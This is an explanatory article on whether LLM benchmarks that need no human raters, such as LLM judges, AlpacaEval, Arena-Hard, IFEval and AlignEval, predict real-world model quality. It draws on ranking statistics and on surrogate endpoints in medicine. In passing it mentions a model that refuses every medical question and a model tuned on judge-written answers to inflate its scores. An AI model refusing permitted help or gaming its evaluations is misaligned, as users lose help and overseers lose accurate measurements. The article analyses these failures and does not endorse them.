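# Whether benchmark rankings predict deployed model quality: the validity of evaluations that avoid human annotation

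## Benchmarks, human ratings and the methods that replace them

A benchmark for language models is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, but they also use them earlier to choose among versions in development. Suppose a company must pick one of twenty chatbot versions this week, all fine-tuned (trained further) from the same base model with slightly different data and settings. Human ratings would show which answers people like, but the company has no annotators (people who rate outputs) and can't recruit any in a week. So an engineer runs all twenty versions through a benchmark that needs no new human ratings and recommends the one with the highest score.

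Whether that version will do best after release depends first on what "best" means. Deployed quality, the quality of a model in real use, could mean user preference, measured by how often people who see two answers side by side pick this model's. It could also mean task success, such as whether the code runs or the customer gets the refund. A product manager may look at return visits instead, and a safety team at the rate of harmful behaviour, such as how many conversations in a million contain dangerous medical advice. Improving one of these can damage another. A support bot that fixes the problem in its first message gives the customer little reason to come back. A model that refuses every medical question will give very little dangerous medical advice, but nearly everyone who asks one will be dissatisfied.

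Much of the research on this subject goes under the name "alignment", in a broad sense of the word. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, use it for a model's general ability to follow instructions and give helpful, high-quality responses, with safety as only one part. (An LLM is a large language model.)

### How votes become a leaderboard

The best-known source of human ratings is Chatbot Arena, a free public website that researchers opened in 2023 and a company now runs as Arena. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for either model, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers. The site reveals the names after the vote. Visitors can also choose two models by name and compare them, but according to Arena's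 *FAQ* those votes do not count towards the ranking.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical reason for using comparisons instead of marks out of ten. It is hard to hold so many different people to one grading standard, but each of them can say which of two answers they like better.

The site then has to turn a heap of separate verdicts into one number per model. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each model gets a strength, and the difference between two strengths fixes how often one should beat the other. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

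P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a model with a lead of 1 has about a 73% chance. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. This puts even models that were never compared directly on a common scale, through the opponents they share. The public leaderboard rescales the strengths to something like the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

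Only differences between scores on this scale are meaningful, because adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change any predicted win rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the sample table in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its open-source ranking code, with 1,124 points. The leader of the public text leaderboard in September 2026 had 1,507. These two scores can't be compared to measure progress, because the two calculations may use different zero points.

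Arena's ranking leaves out votes for the fourth button, "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, but the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Voters became harder to satisfy but kept preferring the same models. "User preference" therefore covers both whether people choose a model over its rival and whether they find its answers acceptable at all, and a leaderboard of relative strengths measures only the first.

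Votes arrive slowly. In January 2024, Chiang and colleagues counted around 240,000 votes, an average of 8,000 per model, with 1,000 to 2,000 new ones a day. At that pace, collecting 8,000 votes on one new model would have taken every vote on the site for four to eight days. The site has grown since, but Arena's April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still require at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before a rating counts as stable. Developers may enter unreleased versions under anonymous labels, but every battle must include at least one publicly available model. The twenty versions in the opening example therefore could not be matched against each other, and because each vote would count toward only one of them, rating them all would take at least 20,000 votes.

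Votes also cost money, although Arena gives its voters free access to the models instead of a fee. Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) estimated in *MixEval* that collecting the votes for one model would cost about $2,936 at five cents a vote, a going rate on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. A company testing twenty versions would spend nearly $59,000, and would have to spend it again after the next round of training. Developers still pay for human evaluation, and Arena's paid service for them reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*).

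### Scoring a model without new votes

An annotator-free benchmark can score a new model without new human ratings of its outputs. People may still have written the questions or the answer key beforehand.

The most direct substitute for a human rater is an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides benchmarks that use such a judge into four parts, any of which can differ from one benchmark to another: a set of inputs, a judge, a type of verdict (a score for one answer or a choice between two) and a method for combining the verdicts.

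AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, which its makers chose to represent what users typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the model being tested and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three instructions would give a win rate of 60%. The baseline scores 50% against itself by construction.

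LLM judges tend to favour long answers, so Dubois and colleagues added a correction for length. They fitted a logistic regression (a standard method for predicting a probability) to the judge's verdicts, using terms for which model wrote the answer, the difference in length between it and the baseline's answer, and how hard the instruction was. They then set the length term to zero and recomputed the win rate. The result estimates how often the judge would prefer the model's answer if both answers were equally long.

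Arena-Hard works on the same principle, with harder questions and finer-grained verdicts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) sorted 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked every prompt against seven criteria, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. "Yo, what up my brother" met none of them, while a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video and displays the number in the edited film met all seven. Li and colleagues then drew 500 prompts from the topics that scored well.

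To score a new model on a prompt like the face counter, the benchmark's software gives the judge two programs, one from the new model and one from the baseline, an older GPT-4. The judge writes its own solution, then rates the two programs on a five-point scale from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. The software repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order, since a judge may favour whichever comes first. Across all prompts, this produces 1,000 judgments per model, which a Bradley-Terry calculation turns into a win rate against the baseline.

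Comparing each of the twenty versions with the baseline on 500 prompts, in both orders, costs less than comparing them all with each other, because it takes 20,000 judgments instead of 190,000. Li and colleagues put the cost of the baseline comparison at $20 a model in 2024, which would be $400 for all twenty, and list AlpacaEval at $10 a model.

Other benchmarks do not rely on a judge's opinion. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which uses only instructions that a short computer program can check. Its 541 prompts cover 25 types of instruction, including word limits, required keywords, a ban on commas and output in a set format. One prompt asks "Who built the first artificial ice rink?", requests the name, location and year, and sets a limit of "less than 487 words". The program counts the words but does not check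 the facts, so an answer that names the wrong builder passes if it is short enough.

A program that checks whether a model followed an instruction can wrongly reject a correct answer. If a user wants an email to end with a certain sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold type, a simple text match fails because of the formatting marks. Zhou and colleagues report both a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also tries the answer with the formatting removed, with the first line removed (to skip openings like "Sure, here it is") and with the last line removed, alone and in combination, and it accepts the answer if any variant passes. The program computes both scores per instruction and per prompt, where a prompt counts only if the model followed every instruction in it. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the instructions but followed every instruction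 in only 76.89% of the prompts. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the average of these four scores. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) extends the idea to prompts with images, in Chinese as well as English.

MixEval selects questions from existing benchmarks to match what real users ask, and grades responses with the benchmarks' answer keys. Ni and colleagues trained a model to find user queries in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and collected about two million. For each query they sampled, they added the benchmark question that software scored as closest in meaning. The main version has 4,000 questions and a harder one has 1,000. Drawing a new batch of web queries produces a new version of the main test within a minute, which makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, accidentally or deliberately.

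A typical question is "what car was used in the movie christine", and the answer key lists a 1958 Plymouth Fury. Models phrase their answers in too many ways for an exact text match, so a small language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compares each answer with the key and scores it from 0 to 1. In the worked example in its instructions, the answer "Christine" (the car's name in the film) gets 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo only extracts the letter the model chose.

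Liu and colleagues propose AlignEval, a benchmark that scores a new model as a judge. The model receives an instruction with two stored answers and picks the better one. Its score is how often its choices agree with existing preference labels.

### Scores, rankings and decisions

To compare a benchmark with human votes, researchers usually line up the two rankings and compute Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). It runs from 1, when both rankings have the same order, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. With n models and no ties,

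ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Here are five models with invented results:

| Model | Benchmark win rate | Benchmark rank | Rating from votes | Vote rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 1 | 1,290 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 59% | 2 | 1,310 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 48% | 3 | 1,240 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 35% | 4 | 1,180 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 21% | 5 | 1,120 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the voters had instead agreed with the benchmark about A and B but put E ahead of D, the sum would still be 2 and ρ would still be 0.9. The difference matters to a developer who wants the single best model. The benchmark ranks A first in both cases, but the voters' favourite is B in the table above and A in the second case.

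Spearman's correlation also ignores how far apart models are and how certain their ranking is. In an example from Li and colleagues, two benchmarks both rank the better of two models first, but one gives that order a probability of 0.60 and the other 0.90. The correlation is the same for both benchmarks despite this difference in confidence.

It helps to distinguish scores, rankings and decisions. A score is a number with a margin of error. A ranking keeps the order of the scores but not the gaps between them. A decision based on the ranking usually also involves considerations that the leaderboard doesn't include.

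Models with different ranks can have nearly equal scores. In Arena's text leaderboard for the first week of September 2026, as reported by 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese news site, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 1,507 points (±5) from 27,189 votes. Claude Opus 4.6, on its "high" setting, ranked second with 1,505 (±4) from 72,099. On the Elo scale, a two-point lead amounts to winning 50.3% of decisive votes, and even the tenth-placed model, with at least 1,492 points, should win about 48% against the leader. Chiang and colleagues' own rule defines a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose margin of error lies entirely above its own, which puts the top two in joint first place. Claude Fable 5 also cost twice as much per word, so a buyer might reasonably choose Claude Opus 4.6.

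The engineer with twenty versions will probably face gaps like these. Gao and colleagues note that developers widely use automatic benchmarks to compare versions fine-tuned from the same model, and that these versions perform and behave similarly.

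## Why alignment evaluation uses proxies, and what a valid proxy requires

Suppose the company with twenty chatbot versions found annotators after all. They would spend a few days rating answers to prompts the company had picked. The people who use the chatbot next year will bring their own prompts, and some of them will act on the answers. The ratings would help the engineer, but they would not measure the target, which is the model quality in real use that the engineer wants to know. A proxy evaluation measures something other than the target and uses the result to draw conclusions about it.

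Liu and colleagues call their AlignEval benchmark "a proxy evaluation by design". The phrase suits AlignEval especially well, since it scores models only as judges. But a short argument suggests that it fits every test a developer can run before release:

1. The target is how well a model will serve many people in the future.
2. Nobody can observe that before release.
3. So a test before release has to use substitutes. Chosen tasks stand in for the users' own, raters or a scoring rule stand in for the users' judgment, and a summary number stands in for all the ways an answer can help or harm.
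4. Therefore every test before release is a proxy evaluation, including one that uses human ratings.

### Testing the argument

Whether the target of an evaluation lies in future use depends on why someone is testing. A researcher who wonders whether a model can translate Finnish is asking about the model as it is today. For a company deciding on a release, the target does lie in future use, but the company still has to decide which users count and how much. If programmers prefer version 7 and teachers prefer version 12, the better version depends on how much weight the company gives each group, and no test can determine those weights. A developer has to specify the target before anyone can assess whether a proxy for it is valid.

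Companies do see some real use before a full release. Employees try the model, or the company runs an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some live users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. An A/B test is itself a small release, so it doesn't contradict the claim that nobody can observe the target beforehand, but it weakens that claim considerably because the company can now watch real users with real problems. But the test may run for two weeks and count clicks, while the company wants to know whether customers will stay for years. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, point out that estimating long-term outcomes from short-term ones is already hard when all the participants are human.

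The need for substitutes is the most secure part of the argument, and it applies even to a plain accuracy score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. According to the news site Executive Gov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. A model that gets 400 of 500 questions right has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 80%. Its generalized accuracy can only be estimated, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way if the 500 are a random sample of the broader population. Users' questions may come from a different population.

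Human raters are also proxies, even when they are volunteers who write their own prompts. Liu and colleagues use Chatbot Arena's ranking as their gold standard but acknowledge that it isn't a true one, because its data collection is opaque and may be biased. They use it because they have nothing better and other benchmark papers do the same. An Arena voter may also have less at stake than a user. For example, someone comparing two tax answers out of curiosity can vote for the one that reads better without relying on it to file a return.

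The conclusion follows, but it is weak because it puts a person's vote and GPT-4's verdict in the same category and gives no reason to trust either more. If the question is what people like, a human rating is at least a sample of people's preferences, though perhaps from the wrong people on the wrong prompts. An LLM judge's verdict imitates that sample, so it can inherit the sample's problems and add its own. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the safety report's warning that "benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". How unreliable benchmarks are, and for which purposes, is an empirical question that a general argument about proxies cannot answer.

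### Tasks with checkable answers

Some tasks, however, have a right answer, so they don't need a human rater. Code, for example, can be checked by running its tests.

That is an advantage because no rater's taste affects the score. In a few cases, the check measures the target itself. If a mathematician wants a proof of a particular theorem and a proof checker accepts the model's proof, the mathematician has what they wanted. But to predict how the model will do on the next thousand tasks, a developer still has to choose test tasks that resemble them.

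Choosing a valid proxy is harder than it looks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Contestants can't use calculators, so the question writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Every answer can be checked, but a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers, which have given language models trouble.

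An average over checkable tasks can also hide what a user cares about. Suppose support agents A and B each resolve 90% of test tickets. Agent A fails on the same tenth of the tickets every time, while agent B fails at random. The company could send agent A's hard tickets to a person, but it can't predict which tickets agent B will fail. Researchers at Princeton University made a related point in a comment to NIST, after more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models. They call accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and propose that evaluators treat reliability as a separate objective. They describe their findings as preliminary but consistent with field reports of a gap between agents' benchmark scores and their results in deployment.

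### Construct validity

Psychologists have long tested for things they can't observe directly, such as personality. They call a test construct-valid if it measures what its makers intend. For benchmarks, Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon in question.

Validity covers several narrower properties. Content validity means that the tasks represent every important aspect of what is being tested. Convergent validity means that the scores agree with those from other tests of the same thing. Predictive validity, which matters most for a release decision, means that the scores predict later performance. A benchmark can have one of these without another. For example, two benchmarks that both reward long answers will tend to agree even if users dislike them.

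Researchers can use this vocabulary to check whether a benchmark is a valid proxy. Bean and colleagues did so for 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024, with 29 experts answering 21 questions about the articles. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often used contested terms such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their questions only from readily available datasets. The most common scoring method was exact matching against an answer key, which 81.3% used at least in part. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most of the articles can't easily tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance.

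Just over half of the articles (53.4%) presented some evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, so a developer who picks a benchmark from this literature will usually find no comparison with anything closer to real use. These percentages are rough because two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately (mean kappa 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also covers only what the articles reported, and a benchmark may predict deployed quality well even if its makers never checked.

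*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists problems with construct validity among the systemic flaws of current benchmarking. It reviews about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks, so it is better evidence of what critics worry about than of how common each flaw is. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practices to support validity as "only beginning to emerge".

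### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Even if a benchmark measures what it is supposed to, a developer deciding on a release also needs any model change that raises the score to make things better for users. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, after some deadly mistakes.

A clinical trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, an earlier outcome that stands in for the one they care about. Irregular heartbeats once served as a surrogate for death from heart disease. Patients who had more of them were more likely to die, and the drug flecainide suppressed them. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that US regulators approved flecainide in 1985 for a dangerous heart rhythm, and that a randomised trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra beats would prevent sudden death in people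 who had recently had a heart attack. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but an interim analysis in 1989 found more deaths on flecainide and a second drug, encainide, than on placebo. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, 1,498 patients received flecainide, encainide or placebo before the investigators stopped the trial early.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the case to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the final outcome, yet makes the final outcome worse.

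In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid surrogate. Write T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the final outcome. Prentice's criterion is

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

In other words, once you know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient had doesn't help you predict the outcome any better. Extra heartbeats can't have met this condition, because patients on the drugs had fewer of them but died more often. The drugs must have affected survival in some other way. Even meeting the criterion doesn't prove that a surrogate is good. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that it doesn't guarantee a causal link between the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome, because other factors may influence both.

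In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) distinguish whether patients who do better on the surrogate also have a better final outcome from whether, across many randomised trials, the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve the final outcome most. If the treatments do, the surrogate has trial-level surrogacy. Statisticians measure this with R², the share of the variation in treatment effects on the final outcome that effects on the surrogate can account for. In the ideal case, which *Bivariate network meta‐analysis for surrogate endpoint evaluation* takes from Daniels and Hughes, a plot of one effect against the other has every point exactly on a sloping straight line through zero.

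A surrogate that predicts how individual patients fare may not predict how well a treatment works. Drug treatment leaves some breast cancer patients with no detectable tumour by the time of surgery, and their later rate of relapse, progression or death is less than half that of other patients (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's success in clearing tumours before surgery barely predicted its effect on later relapse and death (R² = 0.03). Another surrogate, survival without a return of the disease, did much better in trials of drugs given after surgery for one type of breast cancer (R² = 0.85).

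*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele for spotting this kind of trap, and all three apply to chatbots. The first is whether the treatment does direct harm that the surrogate doesn't capture. A new version may write better answers but take twice as long to produce them. The second is whether the surrogate and the outcome are correlated only because of some other factor. Model size could be such a factor, since large models tend to do well both on benchmarks and with users. The third is whether the treatment improves the surrogate in people whose outcome doesn't depend on it. A new version may gain its points on programming prompts, while the customers about to leave are asking about their bills.

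A surrogate can also lose its predictive value. In advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on the time until the disease got worse once predicted effects on survival almost perfectly (R² = 0.98 across 10 trials). In a later analysis of 22 trials, R² was only 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the link may have weakened because more treatments had become available for patients whose disease had progressed. Similarly, a benchmark that predicted user satisfaction with last year's models may not predict it for this year's.

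### Surrogacy for language models

Persson and colleagues at Spotify applied this theory to A/B tests in which a language model simulates the users, a method closely related to annotator-free evaluation. They prove that such a test can recover the effect on real people under two conditions, surrogacy and comparability, which together require less than a perfect imitation of human behaviour. Surrogacy is Prentice's criterion with the LLM's response as the surrogate. Given a person's characteristics and the LLM's response on their behalf, knowing which version the person saw must add nothing to a prediction of what they did. Comparability requires the relation between LLM responses and human outcomes to be the same in the new, simulated experiment as in the earlier human data.

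If both hold, a developer can fit a calibration function to the human data:

μ(x, y*) = average human outcome for people with characteristics x when the LLM's response is y*.

The effect on people is then the average of μ for the new version minus its average for the old one. The LLM can use a different scale from people or be consistently too generous, because μ corrects for both.

Persson and colleagues tested the method on old headline experiments from the website Upworthy. In 417 of them, one headline was a question and the other wasn't. The question lowered the share of readers who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's raw predictions showed a drop of 0.045 points, 39% of the human effect. Two flexible calibration methods raised the estimates to 0.072 and 0.079 points, or 62% and 68% of the human effect. The paper's abstract describes this as closing the gap. The remaining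 difference is within sampling error, but "narrowing" would be a safer word.

Past human data can show that surrogacy fails, but they can't establish that it holds for a new change. In one simulation, Persson and colleagues calibrated on two old treatments and applied the result to a new one that also affected people directly, in a way the LLM's responses didn't reflect. The estimate was off by 0.14, against a true effect of 0.72. They conclude that the assumptions are hardest to justify where LLMs would help most.

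A benchmark scores answers to stored tasks, while an A/B test records what users do, so the developer never has both measurements for the same user and cannot check Prentice's criterion. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) therefore works at the trial level, treating each past change to a product, such as a revised prompt or a different model, as a trial. For each change, the team records how far the benchmark score moved and how far the user outcome moved in an A/B test. If score movements predict outcome movements across a class of comparable changes, the team can use the score to decide on the next change in that class. Schultzberg proves that neither trial-level surrogacy nor Prentice's criterion implies the other.

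Even with a good benchmark, most of these decisions still require experiments. Schultzberg gives the example of an invented support agent for which score changes explain 60% of the variation in true outcome changes. If the team accepts at most a 10% risk of being wrong about the direction of the effect, it can skip the experiment and release a change when the score rises by at least 2.94 percentage points, or reject it when the score falls by at least 3.02. Under these rules, 80% of changes still need an A/B test.

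Noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In the same example, a team that correlated its past benchmark and A/B results would find an R² of about 0.24 instead of the true 0.6, because both sets of measurements contain random error. A weak correlation in a company's records may therefore come from small experiments rather than a bad benchmark.

Schultzberg applied the method to 183 Upworthy headline changes, using GPT-4o mini to rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Changes in that rating barely predicted changes in clicks, with an R² of 0.023 even after correction for noise. To qualify for release without an experiment, a headline's rating would have had to improve by 134 points on a 100-point scale. Schultzberg openly acknowledges that clarity and clicks are different things. The case shows that a precise measurement can be useless for predicting a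 particular outcome, but it isn't evidence that LLM ratings fail in general.

### Why a correlation across models is not enough

Papers that introduce a benchmark often validate it by reporting its rank correlation with human votes across a varied set of models. That correlation can be high even when a change in the score does not predict a change in quality.

A construction of Schultzberg's, with models in place of product changes, shows how. Take a group of weak models and an equally large group of strong ones. Within each group, benchmark score and quality both have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. The weak group averages −3 on both measures and the strong group +3. Pooling the groups adds 3² = 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance, which was zero. So

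R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81,

a correlation of 0.9. Yet someone choosing between two strong models would do as well by tossing a coin as by reading the benchmark.

Real benchmarks probably have some of this problem. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that standard statistical methods extract one dominant factor, which appears to be a stand-in for model size. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that safety benchmark scores correlate strongly with general capability. If a study includes models with both 2 billion and 400 billion parameters, almost any two measures of quality are likely to correlate. The engineer's twenty versions are all the same size, so size can't produce a correlation among them.

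Schultzberg calls validation across models "the extreme case" of pooling unlike things. That seems fair for prompt edits and small training changes. But a correlation across models is more relevant to deciding whether to replace a small old model with a much larger new one, because that change resembles the differences among the models in the study.

### When the judge treats two versions differently

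An LLM judge adds errors of its own. Let p be the share of a version's answers that are truly good. The judge's sensitivity, Se, is the chance that it passes a good answer, and its specificity, Sp, is the chance that it rejects a bad one. The answers that pass include the good ones the judge recognises and the bad ones that slip through:

pass rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

Here is an old version and two possible successors:

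| Version | Truly good answers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 62% |
| New, same judge accuracy | 70% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 69% |
| New, different judge accuracy | 55% | 0.95 | 0.70 | about 66% |

When the judge has the same sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) on both versions, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. Here that factor is 0.7, so a true rise from 60% to 70% is measured as a rise from 62% to 69%. The direction is correct, although both levels are wrong.

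Suppose the new version writes in a confident, well-formatted style that the judge tends to favour. The judge now passes 95% of its good answers and 30% of its bad ones, both higher rates than before. The measured pass rate is 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.6575. It has risen from 62% to about 66%, even though the true share of good answers fell from 60% to 55%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the extreme case of this bias, a judge that passes every answer and so gives every model 100%. For comparisons, Schultzberg derives a formula that separates the true change from the distortion. With 0 for the old version and 1 for the new,

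measured change = (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1) × true change + b,

b = (Se₁ − Se₀) × p₁ − (Sp₁ − Sp₀) × (1 − p₁).

In the example, the true fall contributes −3.5 points and b contributes +7.25, for a measured gain of 3.75. When the true change is small, a much smaller difference in accuracy can reverse its sign. In Schultzberg's own case, the judge's sensitivity is three percentage points lower for the new version, and a true gain of 2 points is measured as a loss of 0.25. More test prompts shrink the margin of error around the wrong number but don't change b.

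Such reversals happen with real models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from a standard test. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two LLM judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, because both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. In mathematics the models were only 0.3 points apart, but the judges put Gemma 4.6 and 3.8 points behind, with margins of error that excluded a tie. Fiedler picked biology as an example of failure, so the result doesn't show how often judges reverse a comparison. Still, an estimate with a narrow margin of error can be wrong. Human labels for a sample of each model's answers can reveal the difference in accuracy.

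### Five claims a benchmark might support

How good a proxy has to be depends on what a developer wants to conclude from it. The easiest conclusion to support is a coarse ordering, such as that a company's new flagship model will please users more than its small model from three years ago. The gap between those models is so large that sampling error and a moderately biased judge are unlikely to reverse their order. A high correlation across varied models is good evidence for this kind of claim.

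Ordering close models is harder because small errors matter. If two models have pass rates near 60% on separate samples of 500 prompts, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is about 6 points. Using the same prompts for both models usually narrows the margin, but a lead of one or two points may still be due to chance. Picking the top scorer from many models increases the risk of mistaking chance for quality. If all twenty of the engineer's versions were equally good and their sampling errors were independent, the top score would still be about 4 points above the true value on average.

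Judging the direction of a change, meaning whether it made a model better or worse, also requires comparing two close models, the old version and the new one. This comparison is harder because the change itself may have altered how the score relates to quality. For example, a team might fine-tune the new version on answers that the judge model wrote, and the judge might then give it higher scores for its style. The risk grows when developers choose changes because they raise the score. The best support for a claim about direction is a record of benchmark and A/B results for similar past changes.

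Estimating an absolute rate, such as "85% of customers will get a correct answer", requires still more. Errors that cancel out in a comparison still distort an absolute rate, as with the judge that measured 60% as 62% and 70% as 69%. The mix of prompts also matters. A model that correctly answers 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones scores 72.5% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. If only one in ten user questions is hard, it is right 90.5% of the time.

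This order of difficulty isn't strict. IFEval's checks can estimate fairly accurately how often a model keeps to a word limit on similar prompts, but still poorly predict which of two models people will prefer.

Claims that a model is free of rare failures are the hardest of all. Suppose an evaluator runs 500 independent test conversations, representative of real use, and finds no dangerous medical advice in any of them. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^500. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

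(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

For n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At a rate of 0.6%, a chatbot with a million conversations a day would give dangerous advice in 6,000 of them. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

Most real tests support a weaker conclusion than this. Ten paraphrases of one question aren't ten independent trials, and benchmark prompts are rarely a random sample of what users ask. The judge can also miss failures. If it catches half of the dangerous answers, 500 clean results put an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of failures it can detect and 1.2% on the true rate.

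## Ranking models by how well they judge other models' answers

AlignEval scores a model only on how well it judges stored answers. An engineer who used it to choose among the twenty chatbot versions would have to assume that the best judge also writes the best answers. Before building the benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested whether models that judge answers well also write good ones.

### Generation-evaluation consistency

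They call the link generation-evaluation consistency, meaning the degree to which the models that rank high as writers also rank high as judges. Measuring it takes a set of models M, a set of instructions I and a preference oracle J, the person or model whose preferences count as correct in the experiment. The oracle compares the models' answers to the instructions, which gives a ranking of the models as writers, W. The models then judge pairs of answers themselves, and their agreement with the oracle's verdicts gives a ranking of the models as judges, E. The consistency is the correlation between the two rankings:

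c(M; J, I) = correlation(W, E),

usually Spearman's.

The correlation between models' ranking by answer quality and their ranking by judging accuracy is a property of a whole set of models. It differs from a single model's agreement with itself, such as whether a model accepts its own answer to a maths problem when it checks that answer later. Earlier studies found that models often fail such checks, but the two rankings could still correlate perfectly. If models A, B and C write good answers 80%, 60% and 40% of the time and judge correctly 70%, 65% and 55% of the time, they have the same order in both rankings, even if all three often reject their own work.

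### Fifteen models and one oracle

Liu and colleagues ranked 15 models, from Gemma 2 2B, with 2 billion parameters, to several with about 70 billion, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Every model answered the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard instructions, and the oracle, GPT-4o, compared each answer with the GPT-4 baseline's, once in each order. Each model's score as a writer was its win rate. The 15 models then judged the same kind of pairs, and each model's score as a judge was its agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa.

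Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If GPT-4o picks the first answer in 80% of pairs, a model that always says "first" agrees with it 80% of the time without reading anything. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the model that always says "first", chance agreement is also 80%, so its kappa is 0.

The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.839 on AlpacaEval and 0.971 on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues suspect the correlation is higher on Arena-Hard because its instructions are more technical, which makes GPT-4o's judgments more objective and stable. On WildBench, which has a more even mix of creative writing, reasoning and requests for information, the correlation was 0.938. Removing any one of the 15 models hardly changed the results.

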